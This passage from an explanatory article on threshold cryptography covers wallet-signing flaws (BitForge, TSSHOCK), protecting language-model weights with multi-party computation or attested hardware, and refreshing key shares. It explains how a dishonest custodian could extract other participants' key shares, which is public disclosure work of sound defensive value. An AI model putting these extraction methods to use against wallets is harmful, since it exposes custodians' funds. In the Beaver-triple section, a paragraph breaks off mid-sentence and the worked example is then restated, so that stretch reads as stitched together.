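3. Each recipient checks the value against the commitments and complains publicly if it doesn't fit. A dealer who can't answer the complaint is excluded.
4. Each custodian adds up the values he received, including the one from his own polynomial. The total is his share.

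Suppose the five polynomials have constant terms 12, 30, 7, 55 and 35. These add up to 139, which is 42 modulo 97, so the secret key is 42. Nobody chose it, and nobody ever learns it. If the coefficients of x add up to 10 and those of x² add up to 5, the custodians get the same shares as before, 57, 82, 20, 65 and 23. Multiplying the five commitments to the constant terms gives the public key, 25. To learn the secret key, an attacker would need three of the five shares or all five constant terms.

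Custodians have to check that they all saw the same commitments, for instance by comparing a hash of the full list over the phone. Under a 5-of-5 threshold, a custodian who publishes last could divide the others' contributions out of the public key and substitute one whose private key he knows. Implementations prevent this by making every participant prove that he knows the secret number behind his commitment.

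In 1999 Rosario Gennaro, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin showed that dishonest participants can still bias the public key in a subtler way. They can look at the key as it forms and decide whether to get one of their own members excluded, which gives them a second chance at the result. For example, they could make the key's last bit 0 three times in four. In the researchers' fix, everyone first commits with Pedersen's perfectly hiding commitments and reveals the Feldman ones only when the contributions can no longer change. The researchers later found that Schnorr signatures remain secure even with the simpler method.

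An owner can't use distributed key generation for a key she already has. She can have a dealer split it into shares and then sign with FROST, but any copy of the whole key made before the split still works. To avoid that risk, she has to generate a new key and distribute the new public key to every verifier. For the DNS root, a new key took more than two years to go from generation to first use.

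### Why ECDSA is harder

Many systems can't use Schnorr signatures because their verifiers expect ECDSA, the older elliptic-curve standard. Bitcoin and Ethereum both relied on it from the start, and so do many servers. An ECDSA signature contains the value

k⁻¹ × (h + r × s),

where h is the hash of the message, k is the nonce, r is a public number calculated from gᵏ, and k⁻¹ is the inverse of k. Both k and s have to stay secret, so the custodians need to invert one shared number and multiply the result by another.

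The custodians can reduce the inversion to multiplication. Suppose k is 8 and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The custodians generate a second shared random number, say 5, and reveal only its product with k, which is 40. Anyone can calculate that the inverse of 40 is 17. Each custodian then multiplies his share of the 5 by 17, which gives them shares of 85, the inverse of 8. Nobody can learn anything about the 8 from the 40, because the 5 was random and neither number is zero.

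Multiplication is the main obstacle to signing without assembling the key. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, each secret is shared using a polynomial of degree 2. If each custodian multiplies his shares of two secrets, the results lie on the product of the two polynomials, which has degree 4. Recovering the product of the secrets then takes five points, so all five custodians would have to sign.

The protocols that most wallets adopted let pairs of custodians multiply their numbers using *Paillier encryption*, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by known ones, without decrypting them. Suppose Alice holds 6 and Bob holds 9. Alice encrypts her 6 under her own key and sends it to Bob. Bob multiplies the encrypted number by 9, adds a random number, 30, and returns the result, which Alice decrypts to 84. She keeps 84 and Bob keeps −30. Their shares add up to the product, 54, and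 neither has seen the other's original number.

This is safe only if the numbers Alice sends have the right size and her Paillier key has the right form. Otherwise, she could choose them so that the answer reveals Bob's 9. The protocols therefore require *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince the other side that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. In 2023, researchers found wallets that had omitted these proofs or implemented them badly. FROST's signing rounds have no comparable proofs.

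With RSA, by contrast, signing is easy to split and generating the key is hard. An RSA signature raises the message to the power of the private exponent d. If d is the sum of three numbers, three custodians can each raise the message to the power of one of them, and the product of the results is the signature. Victor Shoup extended this to thresholds such as 3-of-5 in 2000. The signature needs no nonce, and the signers don't have to communicate with each other. But generating an RSA key without a dealer is slow, because the custodians have to find two primes that none of them knows.

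### BitForge and TSSHOCK

In August 2023 Fireblocks, which sells cryptocurrency custody technology, announced a group of flaws it called BitForge. The first flaw affected GG18 and GG20, two protocols that Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder published in 2018 and 2020. In its *GG18 and GG20 Paillier key vulnerability technical report*, Fireblocks describes them as among the most widely used protocols for threshold ECDSA.

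A Paillier key contains a large number N, which should be the product of two large primes. According to *New BitForge cryptocurrency wallet flaws lets hackers steal crypto*, an advisory from Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT), the affected software did not check whether another participant's N had small factors. A dishonest participant could build his N from small primes and then cheat in the proof about the size of his numbers. Each signature then gave him about 16 bits of another participant's secret, in the form of its remainder after division by one of those primes.

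A few remainders can be enough to identify a number. If a thief knows that a number below 97 leaves 2 when divided by 10 and 9 when divided by 11, the number can only be 42. In the best case for the attacker, 16 signatures with 16-bit primes supplied 256 bits, enough for a whole share. *CVE-2023-33241* (2023), the official description published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the requirement as 16 signatures or more, depending on how the wallet had set one parameter, and rates the severity at 9.1 out of 10. Since the attacker could recover the share of everyone who signed with him, one dishonest custodian was enough to defeat a 3-of-5 threshold.

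The second flaw concerned a two-party protocol that Yehuda Lindell published in 2017. One party can send a malformed value that makes the signature valid only if a certain bit of the other party's secret is 0. Lindell's proof assumes that a party who sees a signature fail stops working with the other. Fireblocks found that wallet providers' software instead treated failures as ordinary errors and tried again, which revealed one bit of the key per attempt, or the whole key in 256 attempts.

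Both flaws were simple to fix. In GG18 and GG20, each participant must prove that their N has no small factors. In Lindell's protocol, the software must either treat a failed signature as an attack or require a proof that the values are well formed. Fireblocks tested working attacks on open-source libraries and said that more than 15 wallet providers were affected. It also said that its own protocols already included the necessary proofs. This is a company's claim about its own product, but the design of those protocols is public.

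Verichains, a Vietnamese security company, presented a second set of attacks the same month, called TSSHOCK. The attacks target a proof that participants give about the numbers they contribute during set-up. A participant who passes this proof with bad numbers can later extract the other participants' secrets from the proofs they send.

One cause was that libraries joined the items to be hashed with a separator that the items could also contain. The pair "a$b" and "c" then gives the same text as "a" and "b$c", so an attacker could rearrange his values after seeing the hash. Another cause was that some software ran too few rounds of the proof to save time. The proof repeats a test many times, and a cheater can pass each round half the time by guessing. With 128 rounds he has no realistic chance of passing them all. With 32, for example, he would need about four billion attempts, all of which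 he can make on his own machine before he sends anything.

According to Verichains, a single dishonest participant could extract the full key, in some cases after one signature. The affected software included the Binance library in which Trail of Bits had found unchecked evaluation points two years earlier. Developers repaired it by hashing each item together with its length and restoring the full number of repetitions.

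These attacks worked because a participant's software accepted numbers from the others that it should have checked, not because the mathematics of elliptic curves or secret sharing was broken. A hardware security module can have such faults too, but an attacker has to reach the module first, whereas a threshold protocol has to process messages from participants who may already be dishonest. Newer protocols leave less room for mistakes. A 2023 protocol by Jack Doerner, Yashvanth Kondi, Eysa Lee and abhi shelat needs three rounds and no Paillier encryption. An owner who can choose her signature type still avoids most of these problems by using Schnorr signatures.

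### NIST's call for threshold schemes

The US government has no standard for threshold signatures yet. RFC 9591 isn't a standard either, because the internet research group that published it issued it for information only. NIST's current effort is the *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), published in January as IR 8214C.

The call has two classes. Class N covers threshold versions of methods that NIST has already specified, such as its signatures, encryption and key generation. Class S covers methods that NIST hasn't specified, such as fully homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data) and zero-knowledge proofs. A team must first present a preview of its plans, then submit a full package, which the public can analyse.

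*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026), a message to the project's mailing list, reported that 23 teams submitted 26 write-ups in the first of three preview rounds. NIST scheduled 24 talks for the third round, between 30 September and 13 October 2026. The analysis of the packages is supposed to lead to a report on the submitted schemes, but Brandão and Peralta say only that the report may include recommendations for future processes. The call is therefore unlikely to produce a finished standard soon for companies that must use approved cryptography.

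### Threshold ML-DSA

A large quantum computer could calculate the secret key from a Schnorr, ECDSA or RSA public key, however well the custodians guarded their shares. In 2024 NIST standardised ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature scheme, as a replacement. Its structure resembles Schnorr's. The slides for *Mithril* (del Pino, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describe a signer who draws a random r, commits to it, hashes the commitment and the message to get a challenge c, and answers with r + c × s, where s is the secret key.

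ML-DSA's security, by contrast, depends on small numbers, so the sum can't wrap around to hide the secret. Suppose s is between −2 and 2, the challenge is 1, and the signer draws r between −10 and 10. If the answer, r + s, is 12, then s must be 2. The signer therefore discards any answer outside the range from −8 to 8 and starts again. Each answer inside that range is equally likely for every possible s, so it reveals nothing about s. Real ML-DSA signers need about four or five attempts on average.

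Custodians have trouble with both points. Shamir shares can fall anywhere in the field, and the weights used to combine them make them larger still, so partial answers aren't small. The custodians also have to decide together whether to discard an attempt, without first revealing it. If each of six custodians had to pass an independent test with a one-in-four chance of success, a joint attempt would succeed about once in 4,096 tries.

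*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, the paper behind the *Mithril* slides, uses short shares to keep the numbers small and supports up to six parties. One way to make short shares is to write the secret as a sum of small numbers and give each number to several custodians. For a 3-of-5 threshold, the dealer can make ten numbers, one for each possible group of three custodians, and give each number to everyone in its group. Any three custodians then have all ten numbers between them, but any two lack the number given to the other three. The count grows fast as custodians are added, which is a reason to expect a small limit on the number of parties.

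*Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, uses general secure multi-party computation, in which the parties calculate the signature on secret-shared data. According to the summary published in June by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), the protocol works for any number of parties as long as most are honest. A 3-of-5 threshold meets that condition, since a thief who controls two custodians has only a minority. A 4-of-5 threshold should also stop a thief who controls three, but it would lose that advantage here because the protocol guarantees nothing once a majority is compromised.

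Both designs produce signatures that pass the standard ML-DSA check. Other recent designs take three to eight rounds, depending on what the custodians are willing to trust. One takes three rounds and relies on a trusted execution environment to coordinate the signers. Another needs no special hardware and tolerates all participants but one being dishonest, but it takes eight rounds. In a middle option, two designated machines carry out the size check together, and at least one of them must be honest. This option takes three to five rounds and was the fastest of the three when measured, at 249 milliseconds.

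A quarter of a second is fine for signing a software release but slow for a login service, although the service could sign many tokens in parallel. The larger concern is that these protocols are much newer than GG18 and about as complicated, and GG18 was in use for five years before anyone published the BitForge attack.

### Counting signatures instead

An owner can avoid all of these protocols if the software that verifies her signatures can require more than one. In a *multi-signature* arrangement, for example, each of five custodians generates his own ordinary key, and the software accepts a message only if at least three of them have signed it. (Cryptographers also use the word for protocols that merge several signatures into one.) Bitcoin supports such rules, and Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, protects its root of trust with five keyholders, three of whom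 must sign.

When each custodian signs with a separate key, there is no master key for a dealer to hold, and a fault in one custodian's software exposes only that custodian's key. Each custodian can use a different maker's device. The signatures also show who approved what, unlike FROST signatures.

Having each custodian sign with a separate key makes more work for the verifier. Three Ed25519 signatures take up 192 bytes instead of 64, which hardly matters, but three ML-DSA signatures at the middle security level take up nearly ten kilobytes. When a custodian leaves, every verifier also needs the new list of public keys, whereas a threshold group keeps the same public key when its members change.

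Some verifiers can't require more than one signature. A DNSSEC resolver accepts the root zone's keys if any one trusted key has signed them, so a second root key gives a thief another target without adding a second approval. The same is true of a login system that accepts a token with one valid signature. The owner of such a key can share control of it among several people only at the point where the signature is made, either in a guarded device or with a threshold protocol.

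## Running a model without assembling its weights

Each custodian sends 96 bytes to sign with FROST under an Ed25519 key, consisting of two commitments and one response. Generating text from divided weights takes far more computation. A model that uses all of its 400 billion weights for every token does about 400 billion multiplications per token, and a page-long answer takes several hundred tokens. The model's layers also run in order, so the custodians can't exchange all their messages at once.

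Secure multi-party computation can, in principle, run a model without assembling its weights. The custodians compute on their shares of the weights and end up with shares of the answer, so no machine ever holds the whole model. At present this is much too slow for a commercial chatbot. An owner who needs speed can instead have the custodians release the decryption key only to a machine that proves what software it is running, but that machine then holds the complete weights.

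### Multiplying by shared weights

Most of the work in a layer consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a list of numbers x. The dealer can split W into a random matrix W₁ and the difference W₂ = W − W₁, and give one to each of two custodians. Because

(W₁ + W₂)x = W₁x + W₂x,

each custodian can multiply the input by his own share, and the two results add up to the right answer.

Suppose a layer has the weights 3 and 5 and receives the input (2, 4), so its output should be 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Working modulo 97, the dealer splits the 3 into 60 and 40, and the 5 into 33 and 69. The first custodian computes 60 × 2 + 33 × 4, which is 58 modulo 97. The second computes 40 × 2 + 69 × 4, which is 65. The results add up to 123, or 26 modulo 97. Shamir shares work the same way, except that each result is multiplied by its Lagrange coefficient before they are added.

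Real systems represent fractions as scaled whole numbers, often using 64 bits for each. At that size, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 3.2 terabytes at each custodian, instead of the usual 800 gigabytes.

So far the custodians haven't had to talk to each other, but they can't publish the 26, because someone who sees that (2, 4) gives 26 and (1, 0) gives 3 can work out both weights. The largest Llama 2 model passes lists of 8,192 numbers between its layers, so anyone who saw the inputs and outputs of one matrix for about 8,192 tokens could solve for all its weights. The output therefore has to stay divided into shares, so the next layer's input and weights are both divided. The custodians then need a way to multiply two hidden numbers, even if the owner doesn't mind them reading the customer's prompt.

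### A multiplication with a Beaver triple

If both the weights and the input are shared, the product is

(W₁ + W₂)(x₁ + x₂) = W₁x₁ + W₁x₂ + W₂x₁ + W₂x₂.

The two terms in the middle combine one custodian's share of the weights with the other's share of the input, so neither custodian can compute them alone. The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. It consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Each custodian receives a share of each number before the computation starts.

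Suppose the weight is 7, the input is 5, and the custodians have received a triple with a = 20, b = 31 and c = 38, which is 20 × 31 modulo 97.

| Number | Value | Custodian 1's share | Custodian 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 50 | 54 |
| Input x | 5 | 12 | 90 |
| a | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| b | 31 | 40 | 88 |
| c | 38 | 71 | 64 |

Each custodian subtracts his share of a from his share of the weight, and his share of b from his share of the input, then publishes both results. For the weight they publish 47 and 37, so both learn that w − a is 84. For the input they publish 69 and 2, so x − b is 71. Neither number reveals anything about the 7 or the 5, because a and b were random.

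Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRYPTPEFT*, give the formula for the last step. The product is

c + (w − a) × b + (x − b) × a + (w − a) × (x − b).

The custodians know both differences, so each can apply this to his own shares, and only custodian 1 adds the final term. Modulo 97, they get

Two servers can multiply a secret weight by a secret input without either server seeing them. Suppose the weight is 7, the input is 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The servers hold additive shares of both values and of a random Beaver triple, a = 20, b = 31 and c = ab = 38, which was prepared in advance. The first server's shares of a, b and c are 3, 40 and 71, and the second's are 17, 88 and 64. Together they reveal the differences 7 − 20 = 84 and 5 − 31 = 71, which don't expose the weight or input because neither server knows a or b. The first server then computes 71 + 84 × 40 + 71 × 3 + 84 ×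 71 = 5, and the second computes 64 + 84 × 88 + 71 × 17 = 30. These results are shares of the product, 5 + 30 = 35.

These are shares of 35, which is 7 × 5, and the custodians can pass them to the next step without revealing 35.

A weight doesn't change between tokens, so it can keep the same mask a. Every new input needs a fresh b and a matching c, because a mask is safe for only one number. Whoever makes the triples must not see what the custodians publish. A dealer who knows that a is 20 and sees the 84 can recover the weight, since 20 + 84 = 104, which is 7 modulo 97. The custodians can avoid needing a dealer by making the triples together, for example with the Paillier exchange used in threshold ECDSA, but that takes more computation.

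### Comparisons and softmax

A model also needs functions that aren't built from additions and multiplications. One of the simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Modulo 97, the custodians can treat 96 as −1, 95 as −2 and so on, but a single share reveals nothing about whether the shared number is negative. Xia and colleagues describe how the custodians first turn their shares into shared bits and add them in binary. The top bit of the sum gives the sign, and the custodians then convert that bit back into ordinary shares. The top bit depends on carries from the bits below, and computing each carry requires multiplying hidden bits, so one comparison takes several rounds of messages.

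*Softmax* takes longer. It sets how much each earlier token influences the current one in a language model, by dividing eˣ for each token's score x by the sum of eˣ over all tokens. The custodians can approximate eˣ by (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶, which takes eight squarings and gives 0.3672 instead of 0.3679 for x = −1. Each squaring has to wait for the one before it, and the division then takes further rounds.

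Derbeko and Dolev (2021), in *POLYDNN*, try to avoid messages between the custodians. They replace each function with a polynomial and combine the layers into one large polynomial p, whose coefficients are the secret. The dealer splits every coefficient in two, so p(x) = p₁(x) + p₂(x), and each cloud provider evaluates its own polynomial on an input it can read.

But the polynomial grows too fast for a language model. Derbeko and Dolev found that degree 30 gives a good approximation of functions like ReLU. A general polynomial of degree 30 in only ten inputs has about 850 million coefficients, and two layers bring the degree to 900. Derbeko and Dolev save work by computing each layer's polynomial separately and feeding the result into the next. If the custodians do that with shares, they have to raise a hidden number to a power, which again requires them to exchange messages.

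### What shared computation costs

PUMA was the first system to run a language model with 7 billion weights under secure multi-party computation. It took about five minutes per token with three computing parties, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to give customers assurance about AI services. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes nearly 42 hours. BumbleBee, which needs only two parties, took about eight minutes per token for a model of the same size on ordinary processors.

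*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) still cites those two figures as benchmarks. It also cites the amount of data that two other systems exchanged, about 285 gigabytes for Iron and 60 for BOLT. Both systems were tested on BERT, whose standard version has only 110 million weights. At 400 megabits a second, transferring the data would take 95 minutes for Iron and 20 for BOLT.

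Graphics processors and advance preparation have shortened running times. Kanav Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that their two-party system, Sigma, ran a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights in 44 seconds. Sigma uses *function secret sharing*, in which the servers receive shares of each function, such as a comparison, before the computation starts. They can then apply the function to a masked number with little communication. *FuseFSS* (2026) still treats Sigma as the state of the art for this approach and uses it as the baseline for its improvements.

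The time customers wait excludes much of the computation and storage required. FuseFSS separately reports the time and space needed to generate the advance material for one run. A company that answers requests around the clock has to produce new material as fast as it uses up the old. The tests also ran one request at a time, with 128 tokens and one GPU for each party, which is a small job for a commercial service.

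These papers assume fast networks. FuseFSS calculates its wide-area times for 400 megabytes a second and a delay of 4 milliseconds, rather than measuring them over a real connection. Xia and colleagues simulated the same delay at 400 megabits (50 megabytes) a second. Custodians in different countries would have much longer delays. Derbeko and Dolev point out that SecureNN, an earlier three-party system, needs ten rounds of messages for one ReLU. A model with 80 layers and one such step in each would need 800 rounds per token, which would take 3.2 seconds with a 4-millisecond delay and 80 seconds with a 100-millisecond delay.

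A faster network would remove only part of the slowdown. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested small neural networks with the CrypTen library and found that shared computation was much slower than ordinary computation even with no network between the parties. Adding parties slowed it further, although each had enough processing power to run in parallel. An owner who wants five custodians instead of two should therefore expect slower computation.

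The most promising way to make the protocol more efficient is to keep most of the model out of it. Xia and colleagues add a small private part, an *adapter* trained on the owner's data, to a public image model. The public part runs normally and passes its results to the adapter, which runs under secure computation and sends nothing back to the public part. They also replace softmax in the adapter with additions and multiplications. Their system classified an image in 2.26 seconds with 85.47 per cent accuracy on a standard test with 100 categories. Over the simulated wide-area network, it was on average about 20 times faster than a design that protects only a retrained last layer.

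Unlike the partly shielded models, this design exposes only weights that are already public. But it works only if the valuable part is small. A developer who trained a language model from scratch would have to put all of it under the protocol, and Xia and colleagues left language models to future work.

### Who holds the weights

Much of this research protects the customer's prompt and does little against weight theft. In the typical two-party design, the provider holds all the weights in plaintext and the customer holds the prompt. The customer learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal, but an intruder on the provider's server can copy the complete model as easily as if the protocol were not in use. BumbleBee uses this design, so its eight minutes per token does not show how slow a model would be with its weights divided among custodians.

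PUMA shares the weights and the prompt among three servers, so no server can read the model alone. Derbeko and Dolev also divide the weights among cloud providers, to keep them from copying the model or running it without the owner's permission.

Dividing the weights this way protects them only if the computing parties don't collude. With two additive shares, the custodians can recover the whole model by adding their files together, and no one else would notice. In PUMA, two of the three servers are enough to recover it. PUMA also assumes that the servers are *semi-honest*, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see. Guarding against a server that sends false numbers requires additional checks. Derbeko and Dolev note that protocols based on Shamir's scheme can withstand a minority of semi-honest parties, but only up to a third if the parties may cheat.

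Each custodian in this kind of computation also has to run a data centre that is online whenever the model is, which gives an intruder more chances to break in than a smart card kept in a safe would.

### Releasing the key to attested hardware

An owner who needs the model to run at ordinary speed can encrypt it, divide the key among custodians and release the key only to a trusted execution environment. The machine proves what it is running by *attestation*, in which the processor uses a key certified by the chip maker to sign a statement about the software inside that environment.

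NVIDIA, whose GPUs run many large models, sets out a general procedure in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. A more detailed example is the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for release conditions that the confidential computing company OPAQUE published in 2026. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model's developer encrypts the weights and signs a policy, the *manifest*. This identifies the weights, the hardware evidence required and the approved software, each version of which has a *measurement*, a kind of fingerprint.
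2. The operator starts the software in a trusted execution environment and asks a server called the *key broker* for the decryption key.
3. The broker sends a random number that it will accept only once, so that nobody can reuse old evidence.
4. The software creates a temporary key pair. The processor signs a statement that ties together the random number, the software's measurement and the temporary public key. If the policy requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
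5. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the measurement is on the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so an intermediary who passed on someone else's evidence can't read it.
7. The software decrypts the model's key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and loads them into protected memory.

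From then on, the weights are fully assembled. According to an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, the calculations need direct access to the weights' values. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the memory, but the model runs on unencrypted numbers.

In this procedure the broker also has the whole key. WCM calls the organisation that runs the broker a custodian, although it doesn't hold a threshold share. An owner who doesn't want to rely on one broker could divide the key among five brokers under a 3-of-5 threshold. Each would check the evidence independently and encrypt its share for the protected software, which would combine the shares.

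WCM also requires the software to renew its permission regularly, and to stop answering and erase its key if it doesn't. In the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique cautions that changing a program's state in Python doesn't prove that it has wiped the key from memory. The software must also erase the decrypted weights, since a thief who has them no longer needs the key.

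Most of the evidence that WCM works comes from OPAQUE. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much more limited, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports. It runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The software passes 91 published tests, but these check only its logic, not the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique acknowledges that this is a self-test, not an independent certification. In his own run, the broker released the key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version.

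### Speed, and the approved software

Attested hardware has a clear advantage in speed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which running inside a trusted execution environment added less than 7 per cent overhead. The slowdown is much larger without a GPU with its own protected mode. In *SpliTEE*'s tests (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion weights ran about 14 times slower on a protected CPU than on an unprotected GPU. It was already 13 times slower on an unprotected CPU, so most of the slowdown came from giving up the GPU.

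Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. Siddique gives the example of an approved program with an export function. The program passes every check, but anyone allowed to use the function could take the weights out.

Keeping the trusted program small can reduce this risk. Anthropic describes a *loader* that runs in the protected environment and accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. The rest of the system treats the loader like an accelerator. If the loader runs correctly, the weights should stay confidential whatever the surrounding software does. Reviewers therefore have less code to check for ways to export the weights, but the build server's signing key also needs protection.

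### Trusting the chip maker

Under secure multi-party computation, the owner has to trust that the custodians won't collude. With attested hardware, she also has to trust the company that designed the chip. That company certifies the keys that sign the evidence, and its chip has to keep those keys and the protected memory secret. If five custodians all check evidence from the same kind of chip, a single flaw in it can lead all five to accept false evidence.

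NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes protection meant to stop an administrator from reading the protected machine's memory, an attacker from copying unencrypted weights from a disk, and anyone from extracting them with ordinary debugging tools. More generally, access to the host, the network or the data centre should not be enough to see the weights. The authority that releases the key must also be trusted, because it decides which software to approve. NVIDIA says the protected software can read the weights only after the key-release service has verified the evidence.

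Physical attacks are the main weakness of trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) notes that people choose TEEs largely because cryptographic alternatives are slow, and that current TEEs are not secure against someone who can tamper with the hardware. An attack called TEE.fail has since demonstrated this on recent chips. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack uses a cheap device attached to the computer's memory and defeats the protection of all three major makers, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system.

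*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers also forged a statement with nonsensical measurements and that the check gave it Intel's highest trust rating. Intel and AMD both regard such attacks as outside what their products are meant to withstand. The post reports that Intel can't fix its memory encryption with a software update and that AMD plans no firmware update.

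Forged evidence is a more serious problem for key release than a single exposed machine. If a broker accepts evidence from any genuine chip, a thief can tamper with a server he bought and claim it is running the approved software. The guards at the owner's data centre can't prevent this. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from a thief who has extracted the chip's key. The chip's maker can revoke that key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

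The owner can limit the damage by having the brokers accept only machines that she has registered and placed under guard. A thief would then have to tamper with one of those. This suits a developer with its own data centres, but not the situation for which OPAQUE designed WCM, where a customer runs a developer's model on the customer's own premises. The customer has the physical access that the attack needs, so the developer still depends partly on the customer's honesty, or on hardware that resists tampering better.

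### Imitation through the answers

Neither method prevents a customer from imitating the model through *distillation*, which means asking it a large number of questions and training a smaller model on the answers. The customer doesn't need a share, a key or access to the hardware, because the service provides the answers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names fear of distillation as one reason leading AI companies don't release even their older models.

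Derbeko and Dolev had a similar problem, because enough query answers determine their polynomials, just as enough shares determine the one in Shamir's scheme. They wanted the owner to limit the number of queries, and they expected regular model updates to make old answers less useful. A custodian who has to take part in every computation can enforce such a limit, since the others can't answer without him. A key broker can't count queries once it has released the key, so the approved software has to count them.

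*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet specification, proposes a separate layer of controls to work alongside confidential computing. It covers information that the provider wants to restrict more tightly than ordinary answers, such as the weights or the detailed scores behind each token. Withholding those scores makes imitating the model less efficient, but a customer can still learn from the text they paid for.

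## Custodians over time: loss, collusion and renewal of shares

A secret may have to stay divided for years, and in that time custodians lose smart cards, change employers and die. Suppose each of five custodians has a 0.05 chance of losing his piece within a year, independently of the others. If the owner needs all five pieces, as with plain fragments or 5-of-5 shares, the chance that the secret is gone after a year is

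1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

Under a 3-of-5 threshold, at least three custodians have to lose their shares, which has a probability of

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012.

The chance of losing the secret stays low only if someone replaces lost shares. After ten years without replacement, each share has a 0.40 chance of being gone, and the 3-of-5 secret has a 0.32 chance of being lost. If the custodians restored every missing share at the end of each year, the chance of losing the secret over ten years would be about 0.012. The owner therefore needs to hear of losses early, for example by asking each custodian once a year to prove that he still has his share. Feldman's commitments let a custodian do this without revealing the share. He signs a test message using the share as the private key, and the others check the signature with the matching public key, which they compute from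 the commitments.

### The election that nobody could count

In late 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election for three directors and four officers using Helios, an online system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each had a private key, and decrypting the result required all three keys. Two trustees submitted their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. The IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that the IACR declared the election void and announced a new one from 21 November to 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee.

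The association required all three keys to stop any two trustees from secretly decrypting individual votes. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers seem to have considered this a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the new election they announced a 2-of-3 threshold and written procedures for handling keys. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing his key, the new threshold reduces the chance of another failed count from 14% to 0.7%.

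The 2-of-3 threshold also lets two trustees read the votes. Readers commenting on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed this out, and one suggested a 3-of-5 threshold, which still takes three people to abuse but survives the loss of two keys. A simpler remedy would have been to keep the old rule and have each trustee store a second copy of his key somewhere else. If the copies are lost independently, the chance of failure is 0.0075, almost the same as with 2-of-3, but a thief has two places to look for each key.

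A threshold is also more work to set up than three separate keys. Speakers on Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) said that the standard version of Helios did not support thresholds, and that trustees would need either a trusted dealer or distributed key generation to set one up. Distributed key generation has its own risks, since one of the few references that define threshold key generation for elections describes an insecure protocol, according to a paper summary published by the IACR (2024).

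### Collecting pieces slowly

Time also helps the thief. An eavesdropper with a 0.1 chance of intercepting each of five pieces gets all of them on a single trip with a probability of only 0.00001. But suppose the same five pieces travel 20 times, perhaps because the owner needs the secret every few months. The eavesdropper misses a given piece on all 20 trips with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, so he ends up with all five with a probability of

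(1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵ = 0.52.

If the pieces are 5-of-5 shares and the owner makes a fresh set for each trip, an attacker has to intercept all five on the same trip. The attacker's chance of doing so at least once in 20 trips is about 20 × 0.00001, or 0.0002.

| | Same pieces on all 20 trips | Fresh shares for each trip |
|---|---|---|
| All five pieces needed | 0.52 | 0.0002 |
| Any three needed | 0.985 | 0.16 |

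The second row shows that fresh shares alone are not enough. With a 3-of-5 threshold and couriers this unreliable, the eavesdropper still has about a one-in-six chance of success. The owner would also need better couriers or a higher threshold.

### Share refresh

The obvious way to make fresh shares is to rebuild the secret and divide it again, which exposes the whole secret each time. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how custodians can renew their shares without rebuilding the secret.

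Their method relies on the fact that Shamir's secret is the value of a polynomial at zero. Adding a second polynomial that is zero at that point changes every share but leaves the secret alone. The custodians create this second polynomial together, much as they do in distributed key generation:

1. Each custodian draws a random polynomial with a constant term of 0 and publishes Feldman commitments to its other coefficients.
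2. He sends every other custodian, encrypted, the value of his polynomial at that custodian's number.
3. Each recipient checks the values he receives against the commitments.
4. He adds them all, together with the value from his own polynomial, to his old share. Then he erases the old share and the values.

In the running example, the secret is 42 and the polynomial is 42 + 10x + 5x², modulo 97. Suppose the custodians' random polynomials add up to g(x) = 7x + 3x².

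| Custodian | Old share | g(x) modulo 97 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 10 | 67 |
| 2 | 82 | 26 | 11 |
| 3 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 4 | 65 | 76 | 44 |
| 5 | 23 | 13 | 36 |

Custodians 1, 3 and 5 use the same weights as before and get

14 × 67 + 23 × 68 + 61 × 36 = 4,698 = 48 × 97 + 42,

so the secret hasn't changed. A thief who stole custodian 1's share before the refresh and the other two afterward gets

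14 × 57 + 23 × 68 + 61 × 36 = 4,558 = 46 × 97 + 96,

which is wrong.
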